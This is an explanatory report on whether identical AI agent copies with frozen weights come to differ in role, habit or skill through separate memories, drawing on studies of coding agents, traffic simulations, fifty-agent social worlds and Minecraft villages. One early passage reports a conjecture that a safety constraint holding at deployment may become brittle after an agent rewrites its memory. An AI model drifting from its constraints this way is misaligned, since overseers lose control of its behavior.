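# Do identical AI agents become different when they keep separate memories?

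## What copies share, what they keep separately, and what counts as a lasting difference

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system that generates text, repeatedly chooses an action, such as sending a message or editing a file, and receives the result. One model can run many agents at once. A shop might start a hundred of them to handle returned goods, give them all the same instructions, and let each keep its own notes. These agents are copies because they share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to any given text. The weights usually stay fixed while the agents work, but the notes change, and after a month no two copies have the same ones. Researchers have begun to measure whether such copies come to differ in role, habit or skill, and how much of the difference lasts.

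Whether copies diverge matters when many of them work together, because copies that stay alike probably share blind spots, so using more of them helps little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimates of rough quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, against 0.591 for answers from two different models. If n answers have errors that correlate at ρ, they are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers, so thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a similar limit that adding copies cannot raise. Giving copies different job descriptions may not help much either. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave code reviewers on one model separate briefs, such as security and readability. The rate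 of security flaws fell overall, but certain flaws became more common. Copies that diverge might miss less between them but be harder to predict. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, argue that a safety constraint that held at deployment may become brittle once an agent has rewritten enough of its memory. They infer this from their memory experiments and did not test any such constraint.

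### One cycle of a persistent agent

A language model on its own keeps nothing from one call to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a memory-less function, f(p) → a, which turns a prompt p into an answer a. Anything that should influence the answer has to be in the context, the text the model reads before it responds. An agent therefore also needs a harness, ordinary code that stores text between calls and puts it back into the context when the model runs again.

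Alisch and colleagues describe one harness in enough detail to follow a whole turn. They placed fifty agents, all running Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, in a simulated world with a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. A turn starts when a notification arrives or after thirty minutes without activity.

1. The model reads the persona prompt (fixed instructions that tell the agent who it is), text from the agent's memory store, and the new events in its queue.
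2. It chooses what to do: reply, read further, post something, check the queue again or stop.
3. The harness carries out the action, which changes what the other agents find when their own turns come.
4. The agent may write a note to its memory store, and the note can come back into the context on a later turn.

Once a memory store is too large to fit in the context, the harness has to select which notes to include. One common method, which van Duijn and colleagues describe, retrieves the notes closest in meaning to the current task.

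Writing notes allows small accidents to build up. Suppose a returns agent meets two dishonest customers by chance in its first week and notes that photographs of damage are unreliable. It reads the note, asks the next customers for more proof, gets into more arguments and writes notes about those. This is called path dependence, meaning that early, partly accidental events shape later behavior. The notes are also selective. Alisch and colleagues suggest that an agent with an anxious persona would be more likely to record being ignored than one with a persona built around its tasks. This is a conjecture, but it fits the design, since each agent decides what to write down.

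Studies differ in how alike the agents are at the start. Each of the fifty agents in Alisch and colleagues' study had a different persona, so a difference between two of them could come from the persona rather than from experience. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, came closer to an identical start. They put ten agents with the same model, no personality and no memories on a 50 × 50 grid, and only the agents' random positions differed. Any later difference had to come from position, chance or what happened during the run.

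### Where a difference can sit

Two copies on the returns desk can differ in five places, and the remedy that would make them alike again is different for each.

| Place | Example | What removes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A single random choice | One copy opens its email with an apology, the other with a question | Running the same request again, several times |
| The current conversation | After a rude customer, one copy's replies grow curt | A context reset, the removal of some or all of the accumulated text |
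| The memory store | One copy has a note that a certain courier loses parcels | Deleting the note, or giving it to both copies |
| The skill library | One copy has a saved script that compares photographs with the order | Removing the script, or sharing it |
| The weights | Further training on its own cases has made one copy more lenient | Restoring the original weights |

A model normally draws each next word at random from a weighted list, so the same query with the same memory can give different outputs. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) raises this as a difficulty for the idea of a single continuing agent. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents ran each of 19 tasks ten times. They scored 0.87 for keeping to the same sequence of tools but only 0.69 for keeping details the same, such as search terms, date formats and the wording of messages. Two copies would therefore write noticeably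 different emails even before either had any history.

Conversation, memory store and skill library are all text or code outside the weights, and surveys of agent memory classify them differently. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) divides memory into what is in the weights, in the context and in external storage. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) makes a finer division, using a returns desk as its example. Each request leaves a record of what happened. After hundreds of requests, the agent may condense these records into a rule, for instance that a customer whose goods arrived damaged within seven days can have an express replacement. A stored script then gives the steps for processing the return. The script belongs in a skill library, a store of procedures, code or written lessons that an agent reuses. Unlike a note, it can change what a copy is able to do as well as what it knows. The same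 survey identifies the step from records to rules as a weak point, because summaries written by a model are fragile and hard to validate. Two copies could probably process nearly the same cases and still form different rules.

As long as the weights are frozen, all of these differences reach the model through its context. Two copies given the same context will therefore behave the same way again, apart from randomness in sampling. This makes memory-based differences unusually easy to study by experiment, since a researcher can delete one agent's memory or transplant it into another. Changes to the weights couldn't be removed or transferred this way. Van Duijn and colleagues count further training as a possible form of memory, but judge it too slow for most running agents.

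A copy's surroundings can also preserve its role after its memory is erased. If the copy that became the courier expert loses its memory, the folder of courier complaints still has its name on it, and its colleagues still forward such cases to it. Personality psychologists call this kind of evidence "L-data", which Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, describe as the records that an individual accumulates in the world. An agent's influence can even outlast the agent. Ganesh and colleagues gave one evaluator in simulated hiring panels biased instructions, and the bias persisted in the other evaluators after the researchers removed that one. So if a copy returns to its old role after a reset, the cause may be its surroundings rather than anything it kept inside itself. To find out, an experimenter would have to move the copy somewhere new as well as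 erase its memory.

### Three tests of lasting divergence

In this report, a difference between copies counts as lasting if it persists over time, appears in unfamiliar tasks, and is larger than the variation among one agent's repeated answers to the same question.

A difference between copies is persistent if it predicts how they will differ later, after the original conversation has dropped out of the context. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, tested for persistence in animals. They put 26 genetically identical fish into identical separate tanks right after birth and photographed each one every three seconds of daylight for ten weeks. On the first day, differences between fish already accounted for about 65 percent of the variation in hourly swimming speed. These early differences predicted behavior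 ten weeks later and grew over that time. Laskowski and colleagues suspect causes from before birth, such as maternal provisioning or chance events in the embryo. Copies with frozen weights and the same instructions have no such earlier differences, so they are identical until the first event or the first random word.

Testing copies on unfamiliar tasks separates habits from information. A copy with a note about a bad courier will treat that courier's parcels differently, but so would any other copy that read the note. If the copy is also more guarded than the others when it books travel or reviews a contract, and none of its notes mention those tasks, then something more general has changed. Many studies compare agents only on the work that produced the difference, so their results cannot show whether an agent has gained a new habit or a useful fact.

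For distinct models, Zhao and colleagues have built something close to a ready-made version of these tests. They took 27,803 recorded runs by 80 models and computed 318 features of each run, from how often one kind of action followed another to the share of words that express certainty. After a statistical correction for task and harness, a feature had to clear three bars:

- Split at random into two halves, a model's runs on a task had to give similar averages (a corrected correlation of at least 0.7).
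- Differences between models on one task had to carry over to other tasks (an average correlation of at least 0.3).
- At least 10 percent of the remaining variance had to lie between models.

Only 79 features passed. If three quarters of the candidate features fail to distinguish whole models, most apparent habits of individual copies will probably fail to distinguish one copy from another. Anyone applying the method to copies would also need to measure persistence separately, because the method tests agreement between two random halves of the runs, not agreement over time. The variance threshold is also low, since a feature can pass even when 90 percent of the variance is among runs of the same model.

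### Between-agent and within-agent variation

Even identical agents will differ in their average leniency by chance. Suppose every returns agent gives each claim a leniency score, and any one agent's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 around its own mean, which is the within-agent variation. If the agents are exactly alike and each decides 100 claims independently, their averages will vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 / √100 = 0.08. Among twenty such agents, the most lenient and the strictest would typically end up about 0.3 apart, enough for a manager to mistake chance for a real difference.

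Now suppose the agents' averages have a standard deviation of 0.20. Variances add, so the part that chance does not explain is 0.20² − 0.08² = 0.0336, which corresponds to a true between-agent standard deviation of about 0.18. The usual summary is the intraclass correlation, the share of all variance that lies between agents. With B for the variance between agents and W for the variance within them, it is B / (B + W) for one decision and B / (B + W/k) for the average of k decisions. Here W is 0.64, so the share is 0.05 for a single decision and 0.84 for an average of 100. We can therefore infer very little from one email about which copy wrote it, but can estimate a copy's tendency fairly well from a hundred decisions. *Business Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which models act in a simulated marketplace, reports a share of 0.626 for single runs of distinct models. By the same formula, the share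 would be about 0.94 for an average of ten runs.

Random variation can look like a lasting difference in real data too. In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) had copies of one model drive 22 simulated cars around a ring road, each choosing a change of speed every half second. In the noisiest run whose variation they broke down, the choices at any one moment had a standard deviation of 0.80 meters per second across cars, and the cars' average choices had a standard deviation of 0.30. Independent random choices would have produced nearly all of the spread in averages, even though it looks like a mix of bold and timid drivers. The measurement covered only four seconds, or about eight decisions per car, and averaging eight independent choices would give a standard deviation of 0.80 / √8, or 0.28.

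Memory makes the independence assumption weak. If the 100 claims came in ten long conversations, and a copy's mood in each conversation settled every decision in it, the copy made only ten independent choices. The chance spread is then 0.8 / √10, or 0.25, which is more than the 0.20 that earlier looked like solid evidence. Saving an agent's state (its memory store and conversation history) and running it several times from that point gives a safer estimate of within-agent variation. Alisch and colleagues built their system to allow this kind of measurement. They freeze each agent at scheduled checkpoints and examine the frozen version outside the running world.

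Qi and Guan's criterion for a stable driving style is whether the same agent develops it again after everything is restarted. This works for differences present from the start, in a persona or a position. It would miss a habit that an agent picked up from its own accidents, because a fresh run brings different accidents. Such a habit could last for months in one run and never appear in another.

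## Repeated runs from the same starting point

Two copies with the same weights and the same context can differ from the first word they write. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It samples each token and adds it to the context, so each token affects the ones that follow. If one copy of an agent handling returns opens its reply with "Sorry" and another opens with "Which", each then continues from a different text. Different sentences can also lead the copies to run different searches, and the results are added to their contexts too.

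To measure how much an agent's behavior varies by chance, researchers can run it many times from the same starting point. Any lasting difference between copies has to exceed that variation.

### Sixty thousand software repairs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults with automated tests that check each repair. They combined three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two harnesses and two randomness settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations on the whole set ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Every attempt started afresh, so the agents had a conversation history while they worked but kept no memory from one task to the next.

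An agent repaired 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points more of the faults in its best run than in its worst, depending on the combination of model and harness. DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, for example, repaired between 28.8 and 32.4 percent. The standard deviation across ten runs was between 0.7 and 1.8 points.

These figures look small because averaging over 500 tasks cancels most of the random variation. Results varied far more between runs on single tasks. In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview repaired 34.4 percent of the faults on an average run. Over five attempts, it repaired 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent every time. So on about 37 percent of the tasks, some of five copies would have succeeded and others would have failed. For Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, the figure is 27 percent.

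Comparing two copies by their success rates therefore takes a lot of data. If run scores have a standard deviation of σ and the true difference between two agents is Δ, each agent needs about 2 × (2.8σ/Δ)² complete runs. That gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With σ at 1.5 points, the median in this study, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs (4,500 tasks) per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36 runs per agent.

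### Why temperature 0 does not keep copies identical

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A temperature of 0 removes the randomness because the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory identical contexts produce identical runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues located the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the split by only a few dozen tokens. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median position moved from token 5 at the model's recommended temperature to token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it moved from token 9 to token 32.

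The remaining differences come from how computers do arithmetic. They round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. These tiny changes affect the output only when two candidate tokens have almost the same probability, because their ranking can then flip. A short answer may contain no near tie, in which case its runs will match, but an agent that writes thousands of tokens will probably produce one. Its tools can also introduce differences, for instance when a command takes longer than it did in an earlier run.

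Setting the temperature to 0 did not make runs converge again after they had diverged. In all six pairings of a model with a harness, scores varied at least as much from run to run at temperature 0 as at the usual temperature. Qwen3-32B's standard deviation in the simpler harness rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Removing random sampling can also lower an agent's success rate. DeepSWE-preview's fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent in the same harness, although Devstral-2's barely changed.

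### From a different word to a different result

A difference in wording sometimes seems to affect whether a run succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, had to add a feature to Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then the model planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the run with the narrower plan, it searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the run with the broader plan, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

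The example shows how a chance difference in wording can lead to larger differences, but it can't prove that the wording decided the result. Many more choices followed token 94 in both runs, and any of them could have affected the outcome. A proper test would start many runs just after each of the two phrases and compare the two groups' success rates.

Some evidence suggests that the decisive differences usually come later. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analyzed records of 22 models attempting 108 tasks three times each, using tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. In 515 of 2,286 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Lee compared the successes with the failures within each combination, which held the model and task constant.

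For each task, Lee defined a canonical path as the set of tools used by more than half of the successful runs, counting only runs by other model families. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with this set, divided by the number of tools that appear in either the run or the set. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed runs of the same model on the same task. However, there was no reliable gap during the first half of a run, and a run's first tool did not predict its result. After a call to a tool outside the canonical set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, against a baseline of 18.1 percent.

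This is compatible with a split at the fifth token, because two runs can word their plans differently from the start and still use the same tools for much of the task. Lee concludes that many failures come from gradual drift off the path rather than from a single early mistake. The timing of the drift is less certain. Early in a run, an agent has used only one or two tools, so adherence is low in every run and has little room to differ. Late in a run, an agent may try unusual tools because it is already failing. Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured factor could cause both the drift and the failure, and proposes to test this by branching runs partway through and steering some of them back onto the path.

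In both studies, chance differences between runs don't carry over to the next task. An agent that took a strange route through one repair starts the next with a clean context, so it has no reason to take a strange route again.

### Driving styles that belong to a run

The cars in Qi and Guan's traffic simulation make hundreds of decisions in a row, so they could in principle form habits. Copies of GLM-4-Flash with the same instructions drove all 22 cars, which started at the same speed and were evenly spaced around a ring.

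The agents soon disagreed. Ten seconds into one run, three cars were moving at the same speed with about five meters of road ahead of them. Two chose to slow down by 0.1 meters per second, and the third chose to speed up by 0.5. In 107 of that run's 600 decision rounds, at least two cars in very similar situations made opposite choices.

To find out whether some cars were bolder than others, Qi and Guan compared the spread of individual choices (per-call variation) with the spread of the cars' averages (per-agent variation). Per-call variation was larger in every run, by a factor of up to 4.8. The cars' averages did differ within a run, but none of the 22 cars kept the same lean, toward speeding up or toward slowing down, across all five runs. If a coin toss decided each car's lean in each run, one or two cars would be expected to match all five times, and there would be about a one in four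 chance that none did, so the result is consistent with chance. Qi and Guan conclude that differences between the cars emerge during a run and are not built into the agents.

Any other result would have been surprising, since nothing in a car's instructions or starting position set it apart from the others. The design is also poorly suited to showing whether a style lasts within one long run. Cars on a ring cannot overtake, so their average speeds have to be nearly equal whatever their drivers are like. This could explain why the cars' average desired speeds over a full five-minute run had a standard deviation of only 0.04 meters per second.

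The agents also had almost no memory. Before each decision, the model received the car's current speed, the gap to the car ahead, their relative speed and a record of these values over the previous five seconds. Qi and Guan describe no notes and no store of earlier reasoning. An agent that had braked hard twenty seconds earlier had no record of it, and that choice could affect later ones only through the positions and speeds of the cars, for example by leaving a short gap behind and a long one in front. The study therefore measures the effects of chance and surroundings without lasting memory. It doesn't test whether an agent that kept notes would develop a cautious style from an early run of cautious choices.

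Chance could nevertheless decide what happened to the whole group. In eleven runs, the model controlled only five cars and a standard car-following formula controlled the other 17. Traffic kept flowing in five of these runs and collapsed into stop-and-go traffic in six, and no run fell in between. In runs where the model controlled every car, reducing the temperature from 0.6 to 0.1 lowered the variation in speed only from 2.12 to 1.97 meters per second. Qi and Guan take this as evidence that sampling randomness does not explain the waves. That seems too strong, given how little randomness it took to separate the coding agents. If a tiny difference is enough to start a wave, making the differences smaller may not prevent it.

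### What memory could add: a model with two roles

In Lee's data, one unusual tool call made the next one more likely. If each call depended only on the one before it, the effect would fade to about 5 percent after two calls (0.227²) and 1 percent after three. With a memory store, by contrast, an old note may affect the agent as much as a new one for as long as the harness keeps supplying it.

A small model illustrates what follows from this, though it does not describe any real agent. Suppose an agent on the returns desk handles either courier complaints or damage claims, and starts with one note about each. Every day it picks a role with a probability equal to that role's share of its notes, then writes one more note about that role. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn.

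After two days, the probability that the agent has handled couriers twice is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability that it has handled damage twice is also 1/3, as is the probability that it has done one of each. More generally, any particular sequence of a courier days and b damage days, with a + b = n, has probability a! b! / (n + 1)!, and there are n! / (a! b!) such sequences. The product is 1 / (n + 1), so every possible number of courier days is equally likely. In the long run, the courier share of a copy's notes settles at a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Two random points on a line of length 1 are on average one third apart, so the long-run courier shares of two copies with the same weights, instructions and first notes differ by one third on average.

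The earliest notes affect the share of courier notes most. The first new note moves the share from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3, while the hundredth moves it by less than 0.01. A copy with nine courier notes out of twelve will end with a share of 0.75 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.12. With 75 courier notes out of 100, the average is the same but the standard deviation is only 0.04. By then the copy has a fairly settled role, although nothing about its task or abilities favored that role.

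Real models also have default tendencies, which they follow when the context does not push them elsewhere. Suppose that on a fraction e of days the agent ignores its notes and picks couriers with a fixed probability d. If a share x of its t notes so far are about couriers, the next note is about couriers with probability (1 − e)x + ed. The expected change in the share is then −e(x − d) / (t + 1). Each new note therefore multiplies the expected gap between the share and d by 1 − e / (t + 1), and over many notes the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−e).

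The expected gap shrinks very slowly when e is small. Halving it takes 2^(1/e) times as many notes. With e = 0.5 the factor is 4, but with e = 0.1 it is 1,024, so an agent with 20 notes would need about 20,000 before the default halved the gap left by its early luck. The typical difference between two copies shrinks at the same slow rate as long as e is below one half.

An experiment of ordinary length could easily be too short to show that such a difference is temporary. With e = 0.1, the expected gap would shrink by only 7 percent between 100 and 200 notes, which would probably be too little to distinguish from noise. Stable roles over a few hundred events are therefore weak evidence that the roles would last forever.

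The way an agent uses its notes could change the outcome. If it always picked the role with more notes, its first choice would determine all the later ones. If the harness supplied only the ten latest notes, all ten would eventually record the same role by chance, and the agent could then leave that role only when its default overrode the notes. Researchers need to measure how strongly past notes influence a real agent's next choice, and how often something else overrides them.

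### Ten repetitions of a fifty-agent world

Alisch and colleagues ran a simulated world of fifty agents ten times, for about 700 hours in total, and these agents did have memory. Each run began with the same personas, the same schedule and empty memories, and the agents had no assigned task. The researchers did not fix random seeds, so the runs differed only because of sampling and the changes in timing it caused.

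The agents within each world have different personas, so the relevant copies are the ten versions of the same persona, one per world. They start with the same model, the same persona prompt and an empty memory, and then have different histories.

The worlds as a whole developed in much the same way. Agents contacted many others in the first hours and then narrowed to a few partners. A pair counted as lasting if the two were in contact in each of at least seven consecutive hours, and reading the other's posts counted as contact. A pair with a shorter run of contact had a 57 percent chance of falling silent in the next hour and a 4 percent chance of becoming a lasting pair. A pair that had fallen silent had only a 1.4 percent chance per hour of resuming contact.

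Of 37 measures of the worlds, 32 met the study's criterion for stability, a standard deviation across worlds below 0.71 times the mean. This criterion is loose, but most measures were well within it. The median ratio of standard deviation to mean was 0.17 among the 31 measures that Alisch and colleagues plotted. The five measures that failed, such as the tendency to contact agents from the same region, had averages close to zero, which makes this ratio large. All of these measures describe whole worlds, however, and a town could have the same number of friendships each time its history was repeated, but between entirely different people.

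#### How many pairs came back

Fifty agents can form 1,225 pairs, and on average 81 pairs lasted per world. Alisch and colleagues compared the pairs that lasted in several worlds with a chance model that kept each agent's number of lasting partners in each world but shuffled who those partners were. In this model, the same popular agents would pair up in more than one world fairly often by chance.

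| Worlds in which the pair lasted | Pairs observed | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 544 | 549.1 |
| At least 2 | 174 | 188.8 |
| At least 3 | 56 | 53.3 |
| At least 4 | 23 | 12.2 |
| At least 5 | 6 | 2.2 |

A small group of pairs formed again in different worlds more often than sociability can explain. Twenty-three pairs lasted in at least four worlds, nearly twice the expected number. Something about these personas seems to draw the two agents together regardless of what else happens, and Alisch and colleagues conclude that part of the social structure is a property of the population rather than of a single run.

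Of the 544 pairs that lasted in at least one world, 370 lasted in only one. These counts imply that any two worlds shared on average about 9 of their 81 lasting pairs, compared with 7.6 in the shuffled model and 5.3 if pairs were picked without regard to sociability. An agent had about three lasting partners, and roughly nine out of ten such ties in one world were missing from another, so copies of the same persona mostly had different partners.

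#### How far copies of one persona drift apart

Copies that interact with different agents may still have the same character, and Alisch and colleagues don't directly measure the distance between the ten copies of each persona. Their transplants don't measure it either, because they compare agents with different personas. The best indirect evidence comes from their analysis of how agents expressed themselves. They ran the agents' messages through other language models and used those models' internal activity to score each message on 241 traits and 11 emotions. An agent's answers to a set of personality questions at the start predicted its later average scores for 199 of the traits but only two of the emotions.

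This suggests that a persona's copies keep many of the same traits, while their emotional tone depends more on what happens to them. But the analysis averaged each persona's scores over all ten worlds, which removed the differences between copies. The saved states would allow a direct test. An experimenter could give the ten versions of one persona at hour 65 the same questions several times, then compare the variation between versions with the variation within each one. Questions about unfamiliar situations would show whether the copies' different histories had changed more than what they knew.

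The same persona may find different partners in different worlds because of how its first meetings go. Alisch and colleagues found that similarity of personality did not predict which pairs would last. Pairs that expressed similar emotions in their first two hours of contact, and expressed them more strongly than most agents, became lasting pairs at 1.24 times the usual rate. For traits, the figure was 1.30 times. Such expressions vary from hour to hour, so two personas could meet at a good moment in one world and at a bad one in another.

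It is less clear that mood has an effect of its own. The researchers tested the statistical model on a world it had not seen, measuring how often it ranked a pair that would last above one that would not. Guessing would score 0.50. The model scored 0.65 using expression at first contact. It scored 0.75 using how much the pair talked at first contact and the agents' earlier activity, and adding expression barely improved that score. No experiment changed how a first meeting went, so good moods may just accompany long conversations.

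#### Runs with other models

The returning pairs have so far appeared with only one model and one set of personas. Alisch and colleagues ran ten more worlds with Llama 4 Scout, whose agents also settled on a few partners. Only 11 pairs lasted in three or more worlds, compared with the 21.4 that the shuffled model predicted, and none lasted in four or more. If the effect had been as strong as with the original model, there would have been about a 2 percent chance that no pair lasted in four or more worlds.

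Three other sets of personas, with five worlds each, showed no excess of returning pairs either. These tests were weaker, because even the original effect can't be detected in samples of five worlds. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-4.5-Air ran in one world each, and their agents stayed in contact with an average of 39 and 23 of the 49 possible partners, respectively. When agents have that many contacts, the same pairs return in almost any repetition, so their return is weak evidence of a preference.

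The Llama worlds also show that a single run can mislead. In the first one, pairs with strong and similar emotions at first contact were 1.39 times as likely as usual to last, a larger effect than in the original worlds. After nine repetitions, the average was 1.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

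## Simulated societies that begin with near-identical agents

Every agent in Alisch and colleagues' worlds started with a persona. Other researchers start with nearly identical agents and look for differences after the agents have interacted for a while. These differences can come from chance and experience, but also from rules built into the simulator.

### Ten agents on an empty field

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami ran their ten agents on Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model that Meta released in July 2023. The agents had no goal, and their field was empty, with its opposite edges joined. Each prompt contained the agent's name (a number), its coordinates and its memory, so the agents differed in name and position from the start.

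The simulation lasted 100 steps. In each step, the program called the model three times for every agent:

1. The agent wrote a message, which went to all agents within five squares.
2. It wrote a summary of its situation, using its previous summary and the messages it had just received. The new summary took the place of the old one.
3. It moved one square in one of four directions or stayed where it was. This choice depended only on its name, its position and the new summary.

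Each reply was limited to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. Apart from the latest messages, an agent could carry only one note of up to that length from one step to the next.

Early accidents lasted even in such a small memory. At step 10, agent 0 suggested looking for a hidden treasure, and at step 16 it described trees that stood in a pattern like a map, though the field contained neither treasure nor trees. At step 100, its summary still described an alliance in search of the treasure and an investigation of the trees. Another cluster of agents invented a cave and a hill. An agent's beliefs about the field therefore depended on which agents it had met. This is path dependence, but the part that lasted was a story, so any copy that read the same summary would presumably have joined the search.

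The agents' movements differed too. Overall, they mostly moved up and to the right and hardly ever down or left, which looks like a default tendency of the model. But agents 0, 1, 2 and 9 often stayed in place, while agents 3 and 7 did not. Agents 5 and 8 began to stay only after they had joined a group. Takata and colleagues suggest that being in a group makes agents stay. They also varied the range of the messages, running each range ten times. Agents that could not receive messages rarely stayed, so contact made agents more likely to stay.

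However, an agent that stays near someone who is talking may be responding to the immediate situation rather than acting out of habit. Agent 9 is the best candidate for a habit, because it had company only in the first step but still often stayed in place for the rest of the run. Since this is one agent in one run, distinguishing habit from luck would require repeated runs from its saved state.

The researchers used Sentence-BERT, a program that converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, and plotted the results on a plane. The memories of different agents were widely scattered, while the messages gathered around a few topics. Takata and colleagues suggest that messages become alike because neighbors answer one another, whereas nobody else reads an agent's memory. This seems plausible, but the plotting method distorts distances, so we can't use the plot to measure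 how much more the memories differed. The researchers also didn't compare the differences between agents with the changes in one agent's memory over the 100 steps. Names may explain part of the contrast, since Agent 0's memory summaries open with its own name, but they can't explain all of it because names appear in the messages too.

*OpenLife* (2026) reports a similar contrast in agents that ran for months. At the start of April, the agents were almost impossible to tell apart by what they produced on their own initiative. Telling them apart was much easier by the middle of May and stayed fairly easy through June. Their conversation on Discord, a chat service, remained nearly indistinguishable throughout. However, separate memories are only one possible cause of the differences, because the researchers rewrote the system prompt during the run and the agents did not all use the same model,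 as shown by the different ways they split text into tokens.

### What a personality test can show

Takata and colleagues gave each agent the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator before the first step of the simulation and again after the last. This 93-question questionnaire sorts people into 16 types using four scales: extraversion or introversion (E/I), sensing or intuition (S/N), thinking or feeling (T/F), and judging or perceiving (J/P).

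| Type | Agents at step 0 | Agents at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| INFJ | 9 | 0 |
| INTJ | 1 | 0 |
| ISTJ | 0 | 4 |
| ENTJ | 0 | 3 |
| ESFJ | 0 | 1 |
| ESTJ | 0 | 1 |
| ISFJ | 0 | 1 |

Takata and colleagues conclude that nearly identical agents developed personalities of their own through communication. They also see the agents as dividing into leaders (ENTJ) and followers (ISTJ).

A type only shows which side of the midpoint an agent scored on for each scale. The researchers note that scores on E/I, S/N and T/F were close to 50 percent, and use this to explain why agent 9 started with a different type. With about 23 questions per scale, changing one answer moves a score by about four percentage points, which can be enough to change the letter. All ten agents scored J on the remaining scale, J/P, both times.

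If the final scores on the other three scales were also close to even, and a coin toss decided each letter, ten agents would show an average of 8 × (1 − (7/8)^10) = 5.9 of the eight possible types. The experiment produced five, so the number of types is very weak evidence of how different the agents had become. The percentages behind the letters, with repeated answers from each agent, would be far more informative.

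Random answering is probably not the explanation, however. At step 0, agents 0 to 7 gave identical answers to every question despite their different names and positions. If the model answers that consistently, the later differences must have come mostly from the summaries. But the answers may also have been identical because a small model can tend to pick the option labeled A whatever the question is. If the A options are spread over both ends of a scale, this would produce a score near 50 percent. Reversing the order of the options would reveal this tendency, but Takata and colleagues do not describe such a check.

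Part of the change also had little to do with interaction between the agents. All ten agents left their original types, so some common influence affected them. In the experiment with different message ranges, ENTJ was the most common final type in every condition, including the one in which agents could not exchange messages. Having a summary full of plans in the prompt may push the model's answers toward "thinking". Agents that could communicate showed more types than isolated ones, which supports the researchers' conclusion, but this comparison also counts types, so it has the same weakness at the 50 percent line.

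The questionnaire measured how a short note changes the way the model describes itself. Each test prompt included the agent's current summary, and without it the agents would have gone back to nearly their first answers. The questions have one merit as a test of divergence, since they cover situations that the summaries never mention. But self-descriptions don't show how the agents behaved. If three agents really had become outspoken commanders, their messages should have been more forceful than those of the four ISTJ agents. The researchers had all the messages but report no such comparison.

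In Live Science's *AI can develop 'personality' spontaneously with minimal prompting, research shows*, Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, was skeptical of the word "personality". He called the result a patterned profile that is created from training data and easy to modify. That is a fair description of any agent with frozen weights, but the profile might still predict something.

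Answers to personality questions did predict most later traits in Alisch and colleagues' simulations, but those agents used a much larger model and had written personas, which gave them a consistent character to describe. A questionnaire that can distinguish an anxious persona from a cheerful one may still miss the differences between two copies of the same agent with different notes.

### Roles in a Minecraft village

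Roles offer more practical evidence, because observers can check whether an agent that calls itself a farmer actually farms. For *Project Sid* (2024), researchers at the AI company Altera put 30 agents in a village in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, grow food and craft tools. Each run lasted 20 minutes.

These agents all started with the same personality, independent but expressive, and the same goal of surviving and creating an efficient village. They also remembered the same locations for farmland, a pasture, a forest, a cave with ores and the town hall. Altera's better-known simulations of 500 agents, in which a parody religion spread between towns, used agents with different personalities, so they don't show whether identical agents become different. The agents in *Emergence World* (2026) also differ from the start, because each one's system prompt includes a role,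 such as engineer or conflict mediator.

Every five to ten seconds, each Sid agent chose a subgoal. The prompt contained the village's goal, the agent's traits, its current subgoal and a summary of what the other agents were doing. After the run, the researchers had GPT-4o read the subgoals in groups of five and infer the agent's role from each group. An agent that said five times it would focus on farming to secure the food supply counted as a farmer.

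The villages produced farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most agents kept their roles. When the researchers removed the social-awareness module, which builds up profiles of the other agents, the roles became much more alike and no longer lasted. The roles also depended on the village's goal. Scouts and strategists appeared only in a village that aimed to be a military society, and curators and collectors only in one devoted to art. The researchers ran three simulations of each kind.

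The researchers measured the diversity of roles by entropy, H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the share of agents in role i. It is zero when everyone has the same role. Thirty agents spread evenly over six roles have an entropy of 2.58 bits, while 25 farmers and five agents in five other roles have only 1.04 bits. Entropy describes the village as a whole, so it could stay at 2.58 bits even if all 30 agents swapped roles every minute. Evidence for lasting roles therefore has to come from the records of individual agents over time.

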